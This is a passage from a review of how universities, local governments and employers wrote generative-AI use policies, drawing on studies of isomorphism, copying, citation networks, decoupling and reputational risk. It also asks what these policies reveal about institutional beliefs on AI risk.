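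Jiao and colleagues compare industries only with one another, and the Center for Democracy and Technology's study of American cities and counties does not cover private employers.

Comparing the existing counts would not fill the gap, because they come from different codebooks and often from documents written for different readers. A fair comparison would use staff rules from all three sectors, which is difficult while most companies keep theirs private. Researchers could then use the Australian method and ask a question that a university, a bank and a benefits office should all be able to answer, such as whether an employee may paste a complaint from a member of the public into an approved chatbot.

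## Why did the policies come to resemble one another?

Copying explains part of the resemblance. American local governments and state education departments have openly borrowed from one another and from shared templates. The evidence that universities copied is weaker. They might have written similar policies without copying, because they faced the same chatbots under similar laws and often gave the task to similar offices.

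### Three ways in which organizations grow alike

The usual explanation comes from DiMaggio and Powell's *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983, reprinted in 2000). The two American sociologists argued that the state and the professions had replaced market competition as the main forces making organizations bureaucratic. Once organizations form a field, as universities or hospitals do, their managers make them more alike even while trying to change them. DiMaggio and Powell called this process isomorphism and described three mechanisms behind it.

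Coercive isomorphism results from laws and from pressure by organizations that others depend on, such as funders. Mimetic isomorphism occurs when uncertain managers imitate an organization that seems to be coping well. Normative isomorphism occurs when people with the same professional training bring the same standards to different employers.

The clearest case of coercion is in the US federal government, where the Office of Management and Budget ordered agencies to write a policy on generative AI. Most other organizations had no such order, but they had to follow privacy laws. LaFrance lists federal laws on student records, health information and financial data that American universities must apply to chatbots. None of them prescribes an approach to generative AI, so each university has to work out what the laws require.

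*U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines the advice that the education departments of 35 US states and Puerto Rico give to schools. Data privacy and academic integrity each appear in 97% of the 36 documents. The researchers describe both topics as grounded in law. This convincingly explains why states agree on privacy, but it explains their agreement on academic integrity less well, because schools mostly set their own rules on cheating.

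Legal pressure also leaves room for differences in the details. *Approaching Emergent Risks* (2024), a study of AI risk management in financial organizations, found that regulation had helped make their oversight structures alike, but that each organization implemented them in its own way. It concludes that institutional theory explains only part of the convergence, and criticizes the theory for treating organizations as passive.

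Professional bodies and shared advisers can spread the same standards without legal pressure. The National League of Cities and the National Association of Counties both offer AI toolkits, according to Government Technology. StateTech's *New Guidance Offers a Blueprint for Local Government AI Governance* (2026) reports that MRSC, which advises local governments in Washington State, compiles their AI policies and guidance. The University of Michigan's Science, Technology, and Public Policy Program (2024) drew on existing AI recommendations to produce a handbook for small municipalities, with help from the Michigan Municipal League. A town that follows the handbook may end up with a policy similar to those of towns in other states, even if nobody there has read them. Associations can also pass on a supplier's view of the risks. The National League of Cities wrote its report on AI with Google.

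Imitation is harder to establish, because two documents can be similar even if neither writer had seen the other's work. Researchers in Germany therefore looked at whom the writers cite.

### The German reference study

In *Organisation Hochschule unter Druck*, Graceva, Goerke and Breiter (2025) aimed to cover every kind of German higher education institution by randomly choosing two universities, two universities of applied sciences, and two colleges of art or music in each of the 16 states. Some states had too few of one type, so the sample contained 88 institutions instead of 96. The researchers found 29 official AI policies among them, after excluding pages that only listed tools or linked to outside sources.

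They recorded the links and citations in these 29 documents and compared the texts for overlapping passages. The resulting network has 169 "actors", a term that covers universities, other organizations, laws and digital tools. Of these, 105 are German, 32 are American and the rest come from 11 other countries.

The team ranked the actors with HITS (Hypertext-Induced Topic Search), an algorithm that the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg developed for web pages. It gives each actor an authority score, which is high if good hubs cite the actor, and a hub score, which is high if the actor cites good authorities. Because each score depends on the other, the algorithm starts with equal values and recalculates both until their proportions stabilize.

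Suppose policies A, B and C all cite source P, and C also cites source Q. Each policy starts with a hub score of 1. A source's authority score is the sum of the hub scores of the policies that cite it, so P gets 3 and Q gets 1. A policy's new hub score is the sum of the authority scores of the sources it cites, so A and B each get 3 and C gets 4.

| Round | Hub scores of A, B and C | Authority of P | Authority of Q | P ÷ Q |
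|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 3, 3, 4 | 10 | 4 | 2.50 |
| 3 | 10, 10, 14 | 34 | 14 | 2.43 |
| 4 | 34, 34, 48 | 116 | 48 | 2.42 |

If the ratio in one round is r, it will be (3r + 1) ÷ (r + 1) in the next. It stops changing when these are equal:

r² − 2r − 1 = 0, so r = 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41

In practice, the algorithm rescales the scores after each round to stop them from growing, which doesn't affect the ratio.

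P has three times as many citations as Q but only 2.41 times its authority, because Q's one citation comes from C, the best hub. C is the best hub only because it cites more sources. A policy with a long list of links can therefore influence the ranking more than one that cites only the text it was copied from.

These are the authority scores that Graceva and colleagues highlight, with that of the next university for comparison.

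| Actor | Authority score |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.55 |
| Heidelberg University of Education | 0.29 |
| Hochschulforum Digitalisierung, a forum on digital higher education | 0.27 |
| Perplexity, an AI search tool | 0.25 |
| The next university | 0.11 |

The scores are not percentages, since the top four alone add up to 1.36. They also don't show how many of the 29 policies cite each actor, and the researchers don't report that number.

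Heidelberg University of Education, a teacher-training institution separate from the better-known Heidelberg University, published one of the first German AI policies. Graceva and colleagues reasonably consider it influential, but no other university ranks above 13th. If German universities were mainly imitating one another, more of them would probably rank near the top.

### Does a link show imitation?

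ChatGPT has almost twice Heidelberg's authority score, but a university that links to ChatGPT isn't imitating it. The link probably shows readers which product the policy is about. The high scores of ChatGPT and Perplexity are therefore evidence that the universities were dealing with the same products, which could have made their policies similar even if no university had read another's.

A link to Heidelberg's policy is better evidence, but the writers may have included it because they adapted the text, or only to recommend further reading or support a point of law. In their study of American states, Memon and colleagues count an "explicit adoption" only if a document acknowledges taking something specific from another state, as when Wisconsin presents material as "borrowed from" Washington. They classify everything else as a reference. Graceva and colleagues don't make this distinction.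 They also give no figures for the overlapping passages, which would have been more direct evidence of copying.

The team also coded the content of 20 of the policies, leaving out those that covered only one faculty or department. Thirteen came from universities and seven from universities of applied sciences. All 20 warn that nobody can reliably detect AI-written text by technical means, and nearly all discuss changing exams. Data protection and copyright are also prominent. Many of the universities allow teachers to require an AI tool only if every student has access to it and it meets data protection rules.

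Graceva and colleagues think all three mechanisms contributed. They attribute the similar content to imitation of early examples, such as the policies of Heidelberg and the University of Zurich. They connect shared values such as transparency with professional standards, and they name the European Union's AI Act as a source of legal pressure.

However, universities could have reached some of this agreement independently, since AI detectors are unreliable everywhere and a university could learn that from its own tests. The researchers also describe the growing importance of AI in education as a coercive pressure. But in DiMaggio and Powell's theory, coercion comes from the state or from organizations that others depend on, so a technology that every university has to deal with is a shared problem rather than a coercive pressure.

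The theory is also hard to falsify, because a researcher can treat a law as coercion, a citation as imitation and a shared value as a professional norm. Even a university that wants to stand out can fit the theory. The Jade University of Applied Sciences, for instance, presents a systematic approach to AI as necessary for its competitiveness, but Graceva and colleagues follow the sociologist Georg Krücken in arguing that competition can push universities towards the same standards. Beckert (2010) observes that this branch of sociology has paid more attention to how institutions become alike than to how they diverge.

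### Templates and copied clauses

The signs of copying are much clearer in American local government. Coates' Canons puts "Don't just copy and paste" first among 14 recommendations in its September 2026 advice to North Carolina local governments. The writer noticed that a number of state and local policies contain very similar terms, including some that seem "impractical, illogical, or unnecessary".

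Shared pointless clauses are better evidence of copying than shared sensible ones, because two cities could independently decide to keep confidential data out of chatbots but are unlikely to invent the same useless requirement. The post gives no examples or counts, so its claim is only one expert's impression, but it is consistent with Route Fifty's reporting that cities and counties borrowed from one another.

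Institutions can borrow from sources such as the GovAI Coalition, a group of public agencies that San José organized. The city's privacy staff had found AI suppliers reluctant to explain how they used data, and learned that other governments had the same problem. According to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*, about 50 agencies attended the first meeting in November 2023, and the coalition published its first templates the following March.

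The GovAI Coalition's *A Guide to Our Deliverables* (2024) invites policymakers to "borrow, edit, and adopt" the coalition's deliverables. The policy template covers guiding principles, staff responsibilities, reviews of AI purchases, prohibited uses, responses to incidents, and the retirement of old systems. Governments that fill it in will have similarly organized policies even if they prohibit different things.

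SPUR (2024) reports that by late 2024 the coalition had more than 800 members from over 300 local governments, ranging from Los Angeles to Nederland, Colorado, a town of 1,500 people. Members did not necessarily adopt its templates, though. The coalition hoped that 100 agencies would have policies or practices based on them by March 2025, but that target doesn't show how many did. Its influence may still grow. Macasero reports in *San Jose reshapes AI coalition into nonprofit, eyes global role* that San José is turning the coalition into an independent non-profit that could set AI policies and best practices for local governments.

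The templates also carry federal ideas into local policies. The coalition aligned them with President Biden's executive order on AI, a draft of the 2024 federal memorandum, and a risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In *Subnational Practices in AI Policy*, Klaus and Polsky (2023) had already noticed state and local officials turning to national and international frameworks for guidance. Some cities consult federal sources directly. Tempe, Arizona, reviews state and federal legislation and incorporates it as needed, according to News From The States.

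The federal memorandum binds only federal agencies, so a city that follows it is not being coerced. Because the memorandum was replaced in 2025, its wording can help trace borrowing. If a city's current policy still divides risky AI into "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" systems, its writers probably took those terms from the 2024 version or from a template based on it.

Copying is also well documented in state guidance for schools. Memon and colleagues traced 5,351 references to 328 sources and found that 78% of the documents cite TeachAI, a non-profit that publishes model guidance, and 44% cite Code.org, another non-profit. Some states reproduced TeachAI's text almost word for word. Only 61 of the references are to other states, so the states' guidance seems to have become similar more because they used the same adviser than because they imitated one another directly.

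Organizations that draft policies with AI could end up with similar wording without copying one another. As a test, the Coates' Canons writer asked ChatGPT for an AI use policy for a local government in North Carolina. The result had 28 sections, many of them redundant, and included prohibited uses and risk levels that the writer had not specified. *Technohybridism* (2026) argues more generally that organizations increasingly draft with the same few models, so their texts may be alike before any imitation. This is plausible, but the paper does not measure how many policies began this way.

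### Would they have become alike anyway?

The sociologist Max Weber pointed out that people who open their umbrellas when it starts to rain are responding to the rain, not imitating one another. AI policies may be similar for the same reason. In early 2023, universities learned that students could get an essay from a chatbot in seconds, and employers learned that staff were pasting confidential files into chatbots. Organizations with similar duties could have responded in similar ways without consulting each other.

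Sociologists also use "isomorphism" for similarities that organizations develop independently under the same constraints, so a study can report isomorphism without showing that any organization copied another. LaFrance considers the shared pattern at American flagship universities consistent with isomorphism, but also attributes it to the similar regulations and reputational concerns these universities face.

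Three kinds of evidence could help to separate imitation from a common response.

| Evidence | Expected result of imitation | Expected result of a common response |
|---|---|---|
| Text reuse | The same unusual wording, including mistakes | The same subjects in different words |
| Order of publication | Later policies closely follow particular earlier ones | Similar policies appear at about the same time, with no clear source |
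| Legal systems | Policies are most alike where writers share a language, an adviser or a model text | Policies differ where laws differ, and agree on problems that the product causes everywhere |

Shared wording is the most direct evidence of copying, but researchers would first have to remove standard phrases and quotations from laws, and consider whether the writers had used the same chatbot. The near-verbatim passages from TeachAI are clear evidence because their source is known. The similarity scores that Manikonda and Outlaw calculated for American universities are less useful because two paragraphs can score highly just by making the same point.

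The order of publication can show who might have copied whom. Oregon issued the earliest reported state guidance in August 2023, followed by California in September, and later documents cite Oregon and Washington most. However, early documents also have more time to collect citations. Suppose that 36 states publish one after another, and that each cites one earlier state at random. The expected number of citations for the first state is:

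1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/35 ≈ 4.1

For the 18th state, the sum runs only from 1/18 to 1/35 and comes to about 0.7. Oregon could therefore have many more citations than a typical state even if nobody thought its guidance was better. The same applies to Heidelberg's early policy.

Comparisons across legal systems are less conclusive. Li and colleagues found shared warnings about copyright in the United States, Japan and China, which suggests a common response to what chatbots do. But the differences over bias and social risks suggest that local circumstances matter too.

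In the 2023 studies, German university guidelines mentioned data exposure less than half as often as those of American research universities. This is surprising because legal pressure should be strongest on data privacy, and German universities must comply with the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which is generally stricter than US federal privacy law. The studies used different codebooks, and German universities may have relied on their existing data protection rules, but the gap is still a reason to doubt that stricter privacy law by itself leads to more warnings about AI.

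If state education departments had written their guidance mainly for their own circumstances, states with large rural populations, for example, might have paid more attention to rural schools. Memon and colleagues compared the guidance with eight characteristics of each state, including broadband access, school funding and the balance of political parties, and found no relationship. This is evidence against local tailoring, but it is equally compatible with copying and with a common response.

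The result is also weaker than it looks, because many of the comparisons have little power to detect a difference. For instance, only five documents mention tribal communities. When 35 of 36 documents cover a topic, the smallest possible two-sided probability is 2 ÷ 36, or about 5.6%, so the test can't reach the usual 5% threshold even if the one exception is the most extreme state in the country.

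Chan tested whether prestige drives AI adoption and rejected the idea because universities' adoption scores were unrelated to their global rank. This does not rule out that universities copied prestigious ones. If all 100 universities in the sample had copied Harvard perfectly, their scores would have been identical, and so also unrelated to rank.

Copying therefore clearly shaped guidance for American schools and local governments. Universities' policies can be explained at least as well by their all responding to the same product, and the German citations are too ambiguous to support one explanation over the other.

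### Old responsibilities in new documents

A third possibility is that each office wrote down the risks it already managed. Long before ChatGPT, university IT departments classified data and approved software, and academic integrity offices dealt with plagiarism. When asked to respond to AI, each office could add it to its existing work, and some British universities placed AI under their older misconduct rules. Most universities have these offices, so their policies would turn out alike even if nobody had copied a policy or assessed the risks of AI from scratch.

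Central offices handle data and tools, while teaching staff handle courses, and this division fits the explanation well. LaFrance concludes that universities' responses to AI have reinforced the existing distribution of authority. LaFrance interprets this using higher education scholar Burton Clark's framework, in which the state, the market and academics all influence how universities work.

If this explanation is right, guidance from one university's IT department should resemble guidance from IT departments elsewhere more than it resembles the integrity office's page on the same campus. At the 101 American universities, IT departments set rules on data while integrity offices focused on penalties, which offers some support for the idea. Researchers could test it properly by comparing the text of every pair of documents, grouped by office and university.

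LaFrance cites the 2025 AI study by EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education. Only 9% of respondents said their institution's existing cybersecurity and privacy policies dealt with AI risks sufficiently. But 44% said their institution was introducing or improving cybersecurity policies to cover AI products, which suggests that many institutions responded to the new risks by extending familiar kinds of rules.

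DiMaggio and Powell could reply that normative isomorphism had already made universities similar before they wrote AI policies. Their IT departments are alike partly because the people who run them share training and professional associations. The explanations differ mainly over what the policy writers did after ChatGPT appeared, which published policies seldom record. Drafts, committee minutes and interviews with them would show whether they began with another university's policy, a template or their own existing rules.

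The habits of existing offices may also explain some of the gaps in the policies. Data protection and integrity officers already knew to ask where a file would go or who wrote an essay, but in 2023 probably few universities had an office whose job was to ask what a chatbot might do without permission.

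## Does a policy show what an institution believes about AI risk?

A policy that mentions a risk is fairly good evidence that somebody in the institution thought the risk worth writing about. It is weaker evidence of how seriously the institution takes that risk, and leaving a risk out is poor evidence that nobody there is concerned about it. Misconduct procedures, committee reports and staff interviews can help test what a policy seems to imply.

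### From text to belief

If a university's AI policy warns that AI output may be biased, its leaders may worry about bias. But the warning could also be there because a lawyer recommended it, the writer used a template, or one office cared about the subject and nobody objected.

A warning is informative only if worried universities are more likely to include it than unworried ones. Nearly all the flagship universities in LaFrance's study mention bias or a similar concern, so such wording may be close to standard. Suppose that 98% of universities that worry about bias mention it, and that 90% of those that don't worry mention it too. A researcher who began by thinking that a particular university was equally likely to be in either group would, after reading its warning, put the probability that it worries at:

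0.98 ÷ (0.98 + 0.90) ≈ 52%

Paying for independent tests of AI tools would be much better evidence of worry, because few unworried universities would do it. If 30% of worried universities and 3% of the others paid for tests, the same calculation would give a 91% chance that a university that paid was worried.

Legal caution makes warnings more common, whatever their writers believe about the risk. This is most obvious in investor filings, but employers also have a reason to put warnings in staff policies. If an employee leaks a customer's data through a chatbot, the employer can point out that its policy forbade this.

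A policy's intended audience also affects which risks it addresses. The UK Committee on Research Integrity's *Review and Analysis of UK Institutional Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026) covers 44 universities. At 27 of them, the available guidance was mainly about teaching and student assessment, and only 12 had separate guidance or policy on research. Universities without separate research guidance may still worry about AI-generated data in scientific papers but not yet have written anything for researchers.

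A single office may also have written the policy. If the IT department wrote it, the policy could omit students' learning even if every dean at the university worries about it.

### Decoupling

Even a sincere policy may have little effect on what people do. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) explained why organizations might tolerate this. It argued that many organizations have particular offices, policies and procedures because society regards them as proper, not because the work requires them. An organization that adopts them gains legitimacy and is more likely to survive, whether or not they are effective. It also looks responsible and is harder to accuse of negligence.

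However, following such rules closely can make the work less efficient, so organizations let their daily activities differ from their formal structure, which is known as decoupling. They inspect the work less and assume everyone is acting in good faith.

Meyer and Rowan give the example of a No Smoking sign, which is meant to stop people smoking but also has legal significance. An AI policy can likewise reassure an auditor or a parent while staff carry on as before.

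Boxenbaum's *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* lists decoupling among the theory's main claims about why organizations look similar. If the claim is right, two universities could have almost identical AI policies while their staff use AI in very different ways.

Rule-breaking alone does not establish decoupling, because the employer may not know about it. British council staff, for example, entered case notes into ChatGPT secretly, so their employers may not have known. It would be a clearer sign of decoupling if an employer knew that staff ignored its AI policy but neither enforced nor changed it. The gap between policy and practice also has to last, since staff may not have had time to read a new policy.

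### Risks to reputation

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, argues that organizations manage risks to their own reputations alongside the primary risks. For a university, the primary risk might be that a chatbot exposes a student's medical record, and the reputational risk would be that newspapers and regulators blame the university for it.

Power (2004) presented this argument to accountants in *The Risk Management of Everything*. In a related article, *Risky business*, he points out that almost anything can threaten a reputation, so "reputational risk demands the management of everything". In *Reputational risk as a logic of organizing in late modernity*, Power, Scheytt and colleagues (2009) argue that concern for reputation now pervades how organizations arrange their work and direct their attention.

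Power (2008) argues in *Organized Uncertainty* that risk management also creates demands for proof that an organization has acted. This could explain why so many universities ask students to declare their use of AI. But declarations also help teachers, so the rule alone doesn't show which purpose mattered more to the university.

Some measures are easier to classify. Making users responsible for everything an AI tool produces may protect the university from blame, but it doesn't help anyone find an error. Providing a licensed chatbot makes a leak less likely, regardless of who would be blamed for it. A policy made up mostly of statements about responsibility would fit Power's argument better than one that comes with safer tools.

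Power developed the argument long before ChatGPT. It is hard to disprove because almost any precaution could also protect a reputation, and an institution can care about both preventing harm and avoiding blame.

### The vocabulary and rules of British policies

Illingworth (2026), in *What UK university AI policies actually do*, compared the wording of British universities' AI policies with the rules they contain. On February 16, 2026, he looked for the policies of 163 degree-awarding institutions and found 96 that the public could read. The other 67 had no policy he could find, kept theirs behind a login, or had web pages his software could not read.

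Illingworth made a list of 34 terms associated with detection and punishment, such as "misconduct" and "penalty", and another of 43 terms associated with education, such as "learning" and "support". He then calculated a score for each policy:

framing ratio = detection terms ÷ (detection terms + education terms)

Scores range from 0, for a policy with only education terms, to 1, for one with only detection terms, and the average was 0.215. Illingworth's software classified 83 policies (86%) as mainly educational, nine as balanced and four as mainly about detection.

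This ratio can easily mislead. The sentence "This learning guidance explains the penalty for using AI" contains two education terms and one detection term, so it scores 0.33 even though it is a warning about punishment. Loughborough University's policy scored 0.364 and still counted as educational. The two most common education terms were "learning" and "guidance", which universities use often, whatever the subject.

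Illingworth then read 19 of the policies closely.

| Judgement | Policies (of 19) |
|---|---|
| Designed mainly for detection | 8 |
| Genuinely educational | 5 |
| Educational in vocabulary only | 4 |
| Balanced | 2 |

He concluded that the word count had been misleading for 12 of the 19, the eight designed for detection and the four that were educational only in vocabulary. The University of Southampton's policy, for example, scored only 0.081. It opens with the hope that graduates will be "critically digitally literate", but it mostly lists acceptable and unacceptable uses, with an early threat of disciplinary action.

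Some of these judgements are debatable. Loughborough tells students to save AI output, acknowledge it, describe how they used it and cite it. Illingworth calls this an audit trail for misconduct investigations, but another reader might call it training in good research practice, since researchers also keep records and cite their sources.

Seven of the 19 policies were part of the university's academic misconduct rules. Illingworth judged six of these to be detection-oriented, compared with two of the other 12. If where a policy appeared made no difference, a split at least this uneven in the same direction would occur by chance about 0.6% of the time.

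How the policies were coded and chosen is a bigger concern than chance. Illingworth was the only coder and knew where each policy was located. His codebook had a category for institutional framing, so location may have influenced his judgements. Four of its six categories came from principles in his co-written book, such as trust in students, so a reader with different principles might have sorted the policies differently. He also chose the 19 policies for variety, so they can't show what share of British policies are detection-oriented.

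The exception among the seven was a Durham University policy of more than 9,000 words. It discusses labour exploitation and environmental harm, and it distinguishes misconduct from use that is merely unwise or unethical. However, according to a note in the study, this policy is for a partnership with the Church of England and theological colleges. Durham's other AI guidance is on an internal site, so the policy does not show what the university tells most of its students.

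In every case Illingworth examined, the misconduct rules were older than the AI guidance, so the guidance may have inherited its emphasis on detection from them. He suggests that the mismatch between vocabulary and rules may be unintentional. His study also does not establish a decoupling of policy from practice, because it compares different parts of the same documents and does not examine what universities do.

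### What happens to suspected students

Misconduct procedures are better evidence on this point because they set out what a university will do when it suspects a student. Wonkhe's *AI policies (and related misconduct policies) across the UK* (2026) reviews the procedures of all 140 British universities and finds that they increasingly rely on declarations, vivas (oral examinations) and students' own admissions, with fewer safeguards than students' unions might expect.

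A viva takes up staff time, so a university that plans to hold vivas probably takes undeclared AI use seriously. But relying on students to admit it may mainly show that universities struggle to prove their suspicions. Panels also may not follow the written procedures.

Fairbairn and Sokol (2026) surveyed experienced lawyers for *UK universities' academic misconduct procedures are not fair*. The lawyers consistently doubted that the procedures were consistent and robust, but they probably see mostly disputed cases, which may be worse than average.

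Staff who run misconduct procedures could describe everyday practice better than a policy does. *The procedures of investigating academic misconduct* (Nowak, 2026) draws on a sociologist's interviews with ten academics who do this work at one research-intensive university. Nowak attributes unprecedented levels of misconduct partly to generative AI and partly to the expansion and commercialization of higher education. Some of the concern in AI policies may therefore be about a problem that predates chatbots.

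### What committees discuss

Committee reports can reveal more of an institution's reasoning than its rules do, but few universities publish them. For *University AI Task Force Reports* (2026), Saunders searched the websites of 326 American research universities and 46 selective liberal arts colleges. The resulting inventory now contains 100 reports from 77 institutions, about one in five of those searched, according to an update to Saunders's *What Are Universities Doing About AI?* (2026).

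Saunders writes that nearly every American research university has an AI policy page, so most have published rules without a public record of how they reached them. They may have discussed the rules in private, and the search software also missed some public reports. In a test on 55 universities known to have a report, it found reports at only 42. It had also overlooked documents labelled "reports" because it searched only for "report", an error Saunders corrected in September 2026.

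The recommendations varied with who had set up the committee. Just before the correction, the inventory had 37 reports from committees set up by a provost, a university's chief academic officer, and 31 of them recommended a new or expanded permanent body to deal with AI. Only five of the 12 reports from committees set up by a faculty senate, which represents academics, did the same. Saunders warns that these figures don't show that the convening office caused the difference, and none of the senate reports rejected a permanent body outright. Still, the difference is a reason not to treat one committee's report as the opinion of the whole university.

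A committee at MIT raised many concerns that do not appear in the rules. In January 2026, the university's leaders asked the committee, made up of students, academics and staff, to assess how people at MIT used AI and to propose an AI use policy. In their August report, the members wrote that what they learned had convinced them that the university had to address deeper questions about the value of its education (MIT, 2026).

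One concern is "cognitive surrender", in which students turn to AI at the first hint of difficulty. Another is isolation. The committee reports that fewer students come to office hours or join online discussions, and it heard anecdotally that fewer meet in study groups. Trust is also suffering, because teachers have to police AI use while students fear false accusations and resent teachers who use AI for grading. Some teachers were considering using AI agents as research assistants instead of hiring undergraduates. The committee worries that undergraduates, 93% of whom take part in MIT's research programme, would then lose this route into research.

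The rules that accompanied the report were much narrower. *AI use policy and resources for instructors* (Levy, 2026) told teachers that MIT still had no university-wide requirements for AI policies in classes. Teachers could choose from four optional model policies, which respectively allow AI freely, allow it only as a support tool, require it, and prohibit it. A researcher who coded only the titles of these policies would find four rules about permission and nothing about isolation or trust.

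MIT may still have been sincere. The committee argued that any uniform rule would be too permissive for some classes and too restrictive for others. Its remedies for isolation include group projects, regular in-person work and more teaching assistants, which a use policy can't provide. In *AI and education*, a letter from MIT's president, Kornbluth (2026) calls the opportunities and risks of generative AI a "watershed". Whether MIT pays for the extra teaching assistants will be better evidence of its priorities than the menu.

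The report was also written for an audience. It describes itself as "a call to action", so its writers had a reason to emphasize the dangers. Some of their evidence is anecdotal.

### What employees worry about

In 2024, Wagman, Dearing and Chetty surveyed 66 employees at Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research centre, and interviewed 22 of them (*Generative AI Uses and Risks for Knowledge Workers in a Science Organization*, 2025).

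| Concern | Survey respondents who raised it |
|---|---|
| Unreliable output, including invented references | 44% |
| Privacy and security | 42% |
| Over-reliance on AI | 21% |
| Use of AI to write academic papers | 20% |
| Effect on jobs | 5% |

Employees' two most common concerns are also among the most common in university and government policies. This is some evidence that those policies reflect more than legal caution, although employees may have learned these concerns from official warnings.

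All 22 interviewees had some concern about privacy or security, compared with 42% of survey respondents. The interviewees had volunteered and may have been more concerned than their colleagues. But the interviewers also asked about privacy directly, whereas the survey invited people to describe their concerns in their own words. People may leave out a real worry when nobody asks about it, and those who write a short policy may do the same.

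Employees also raised questions that a general warning about confidential data wouldn't answer. Several wondered whether entering an unpublished paper into a commercial chatbot might count as publishing it and break the laboratory's rules on releasing research. Argonne had its own chatbot, Argo, which did not share data with outside companies. Argo ran an older OpenAI model at the time, and one scientist who managed a team said he used ChatGPT instead for work that raised no security concerns.

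*How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI* (Díaz, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven focus groups with 30 American technology workers, held in late 2023. The participants worried about misplaced trust in AI, convincing fakes, worse relationships with customers, some people's poor understanding of AI, job losses, and the extra work of managing the technology.

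Participants' jobs strongly influenced which risks they discussed. Three of the 30 were policy analysts, yet policy workers made 27 of the 35 comments about fraud and abuse. One had left a previous job because the company could not keep up with fake identity documents made with AI. Communications staff talked more about factual errors and brand damage, while engineers focused on model quality. Most groups contained only one profession, which probably made these differences larger. Even so, if an engineer and a fraud specialist wrote separate AI policies for the same company, the policies would probably name different risks.

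Several participants had little or no guidance from their employers. One public relations worker worried that OpenAI would train its models on her campaigns and had been pressing her company for rules, but said "we have no policy whatsoever". The company's lack of a policy did not mean that its staff saw no risk.

### Do rules change what employees know?

Around the beginning of 2024, Nirschl, Glas and colleagues surveyed 224 Europeans who used ChatGPT at work (*Chat First, Worry Later*, 2026). Of these, 103 said their employer had a policy on generative AI, while the other 121 had no policy or did not know of one.

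The researchers asked participants 11 true-or-false questions about what happens to the data they enter. On average, participants answered only 36% correctly, with "unsure" counted as wrong. For example, 90% mistakenly believed that OpenAI's privacy policy guaranteed to anonymize their personal information.

Participants whose employers had a policy knew slightly more, but still averaged less than 40%. The correlation between having a policy and the test score was 0.15. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in scores that goes with having a policy:

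0.15² ≈ 2%

The policies may not have caused even this small link. Employers that take privacy seriously may be more likely both to write a policy and to have well-informed staff. Well-informed employees may also be more likely to notice a policy.

Of the 103 participants with a policy, 47 said they had to anonymize what they entered, but only 12 said they had to complete training before using AI. Writing a rule costs an employer much less than training its staff, so a rule is weaker evidence of concern than a training requirement. However, ChatGPT was little more than a year old at the time of the survey, and some employers may have added training since.

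Among participants without a policy, those more concerned about privacy used ChatGPT less. The researchers found no such link among participants with a policy, and suggest that having one reduces people's reliance on their own judgement. If so, a policy could make a worried employee less cautious. But the researchers analysed the two groups separately, and a link that is statistically significant in only one group does not prove that the groups differ.

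### Concerns that rules tend to miss

Several of the concerns that people raised in committees and interviews would be difficult to turn into rules for individual users.

| Concern | Who raised it | Why a use policy might omit it |
|---|---|---|
| Students give up at the first difficulty | MIT's committee | Permitted uses of AI can cause it |
| Students become isolated | MIT's committee | It results from many people's choices |
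| AI agents replace student researchers | MIT's committee | It depends on how academics staff their projects |
| Employees lose their jobs | Argonne employees and technology workers | Managers make the decision |
| AI creates extra checking and fraud detection | Technology workers | The duty to check output is part of the problem |

Policies mostly regulate particular acts, such as submitting an essay or uploading a file. The concerns in the table come from the combined effect of many permitted acts, or from decisions that the policy's readers do not make. For example, a student could ask permission to use AI, check every answer, and declare the use, but still stop going to study groups.

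Nobody seems to have searched a large collection of policies for these concerns, so some policies may include them. Some university guidelines warn about over-reliance, which is close to "cognitive surrender".

Unapproved actions by AI were not among the most common concerns at Argonne, although 27% of the written survey answers mentioned using AI to automate workflows. A policy from that period that omitted autonomy risk may have matched what staff thought. The same omission would be harder to explain in a policy written after the incidents of 2026.

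### Can an institution perceive a risk?

A university has no mind, so it can't worry about AI the way a teacher can. One way to define its belief is as whatever most of its decision-makers believe, but its policy can differ from the majority's belief even if they all vote honestly.

Suppose three committee members must decide whether to include a warning about AI agents. They agree to include the warning only if serious harm is likely and staff could prevent it.

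| Member | Is harm likely? | Could staff prevent it? | Include the warning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Most members think harm is likely, and most think staff could prevent it, yet the committee votes against the warning. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. A researcher who saw only the finished policy might wrongly conclude that the committee was not worried about agents.

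Different parts of an institution can also act on different views. In *Universities are failing this AI moment*, Blekhman (2026) points out that the University of Chicago gives everyone there free access to Anthropic's Claude, while its core social science courses ban AI. California State University renewed a $39 million ChatGPT contract, although 40% of its teachers forbid or discourage AI in their classes.

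Blekhman calls this incoherent, but a university could reasonably provide AI for research and keep it out of introductory courses. Students may still find the message confusing. In a 2026 survey of British students, which both Blekhman and Illingworth cite, 37% agreed that their institution encouraged them to use AI and 36% disagreed.

A more useful definition is that an institution perceives a risk if the risk affects its decisions. Saunders uses a similar idea to score committee reports, giving one point each for naming somebody responsible, setting a deadline and asking for money. Researchers could apply the same test to individual risks and check whether the institution trains its staff and enforces its rules.

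By this definition, many universities clearly perceive data exposure as a risk, because they review products, pay for licensed chatbots and restrict what people may enter into each one. The evidence is weaker for bias. Most university policies that mention it give only a general warning, and studies of those policies seldom report that a university has put anyone in charge of testing its AI tools for bias.
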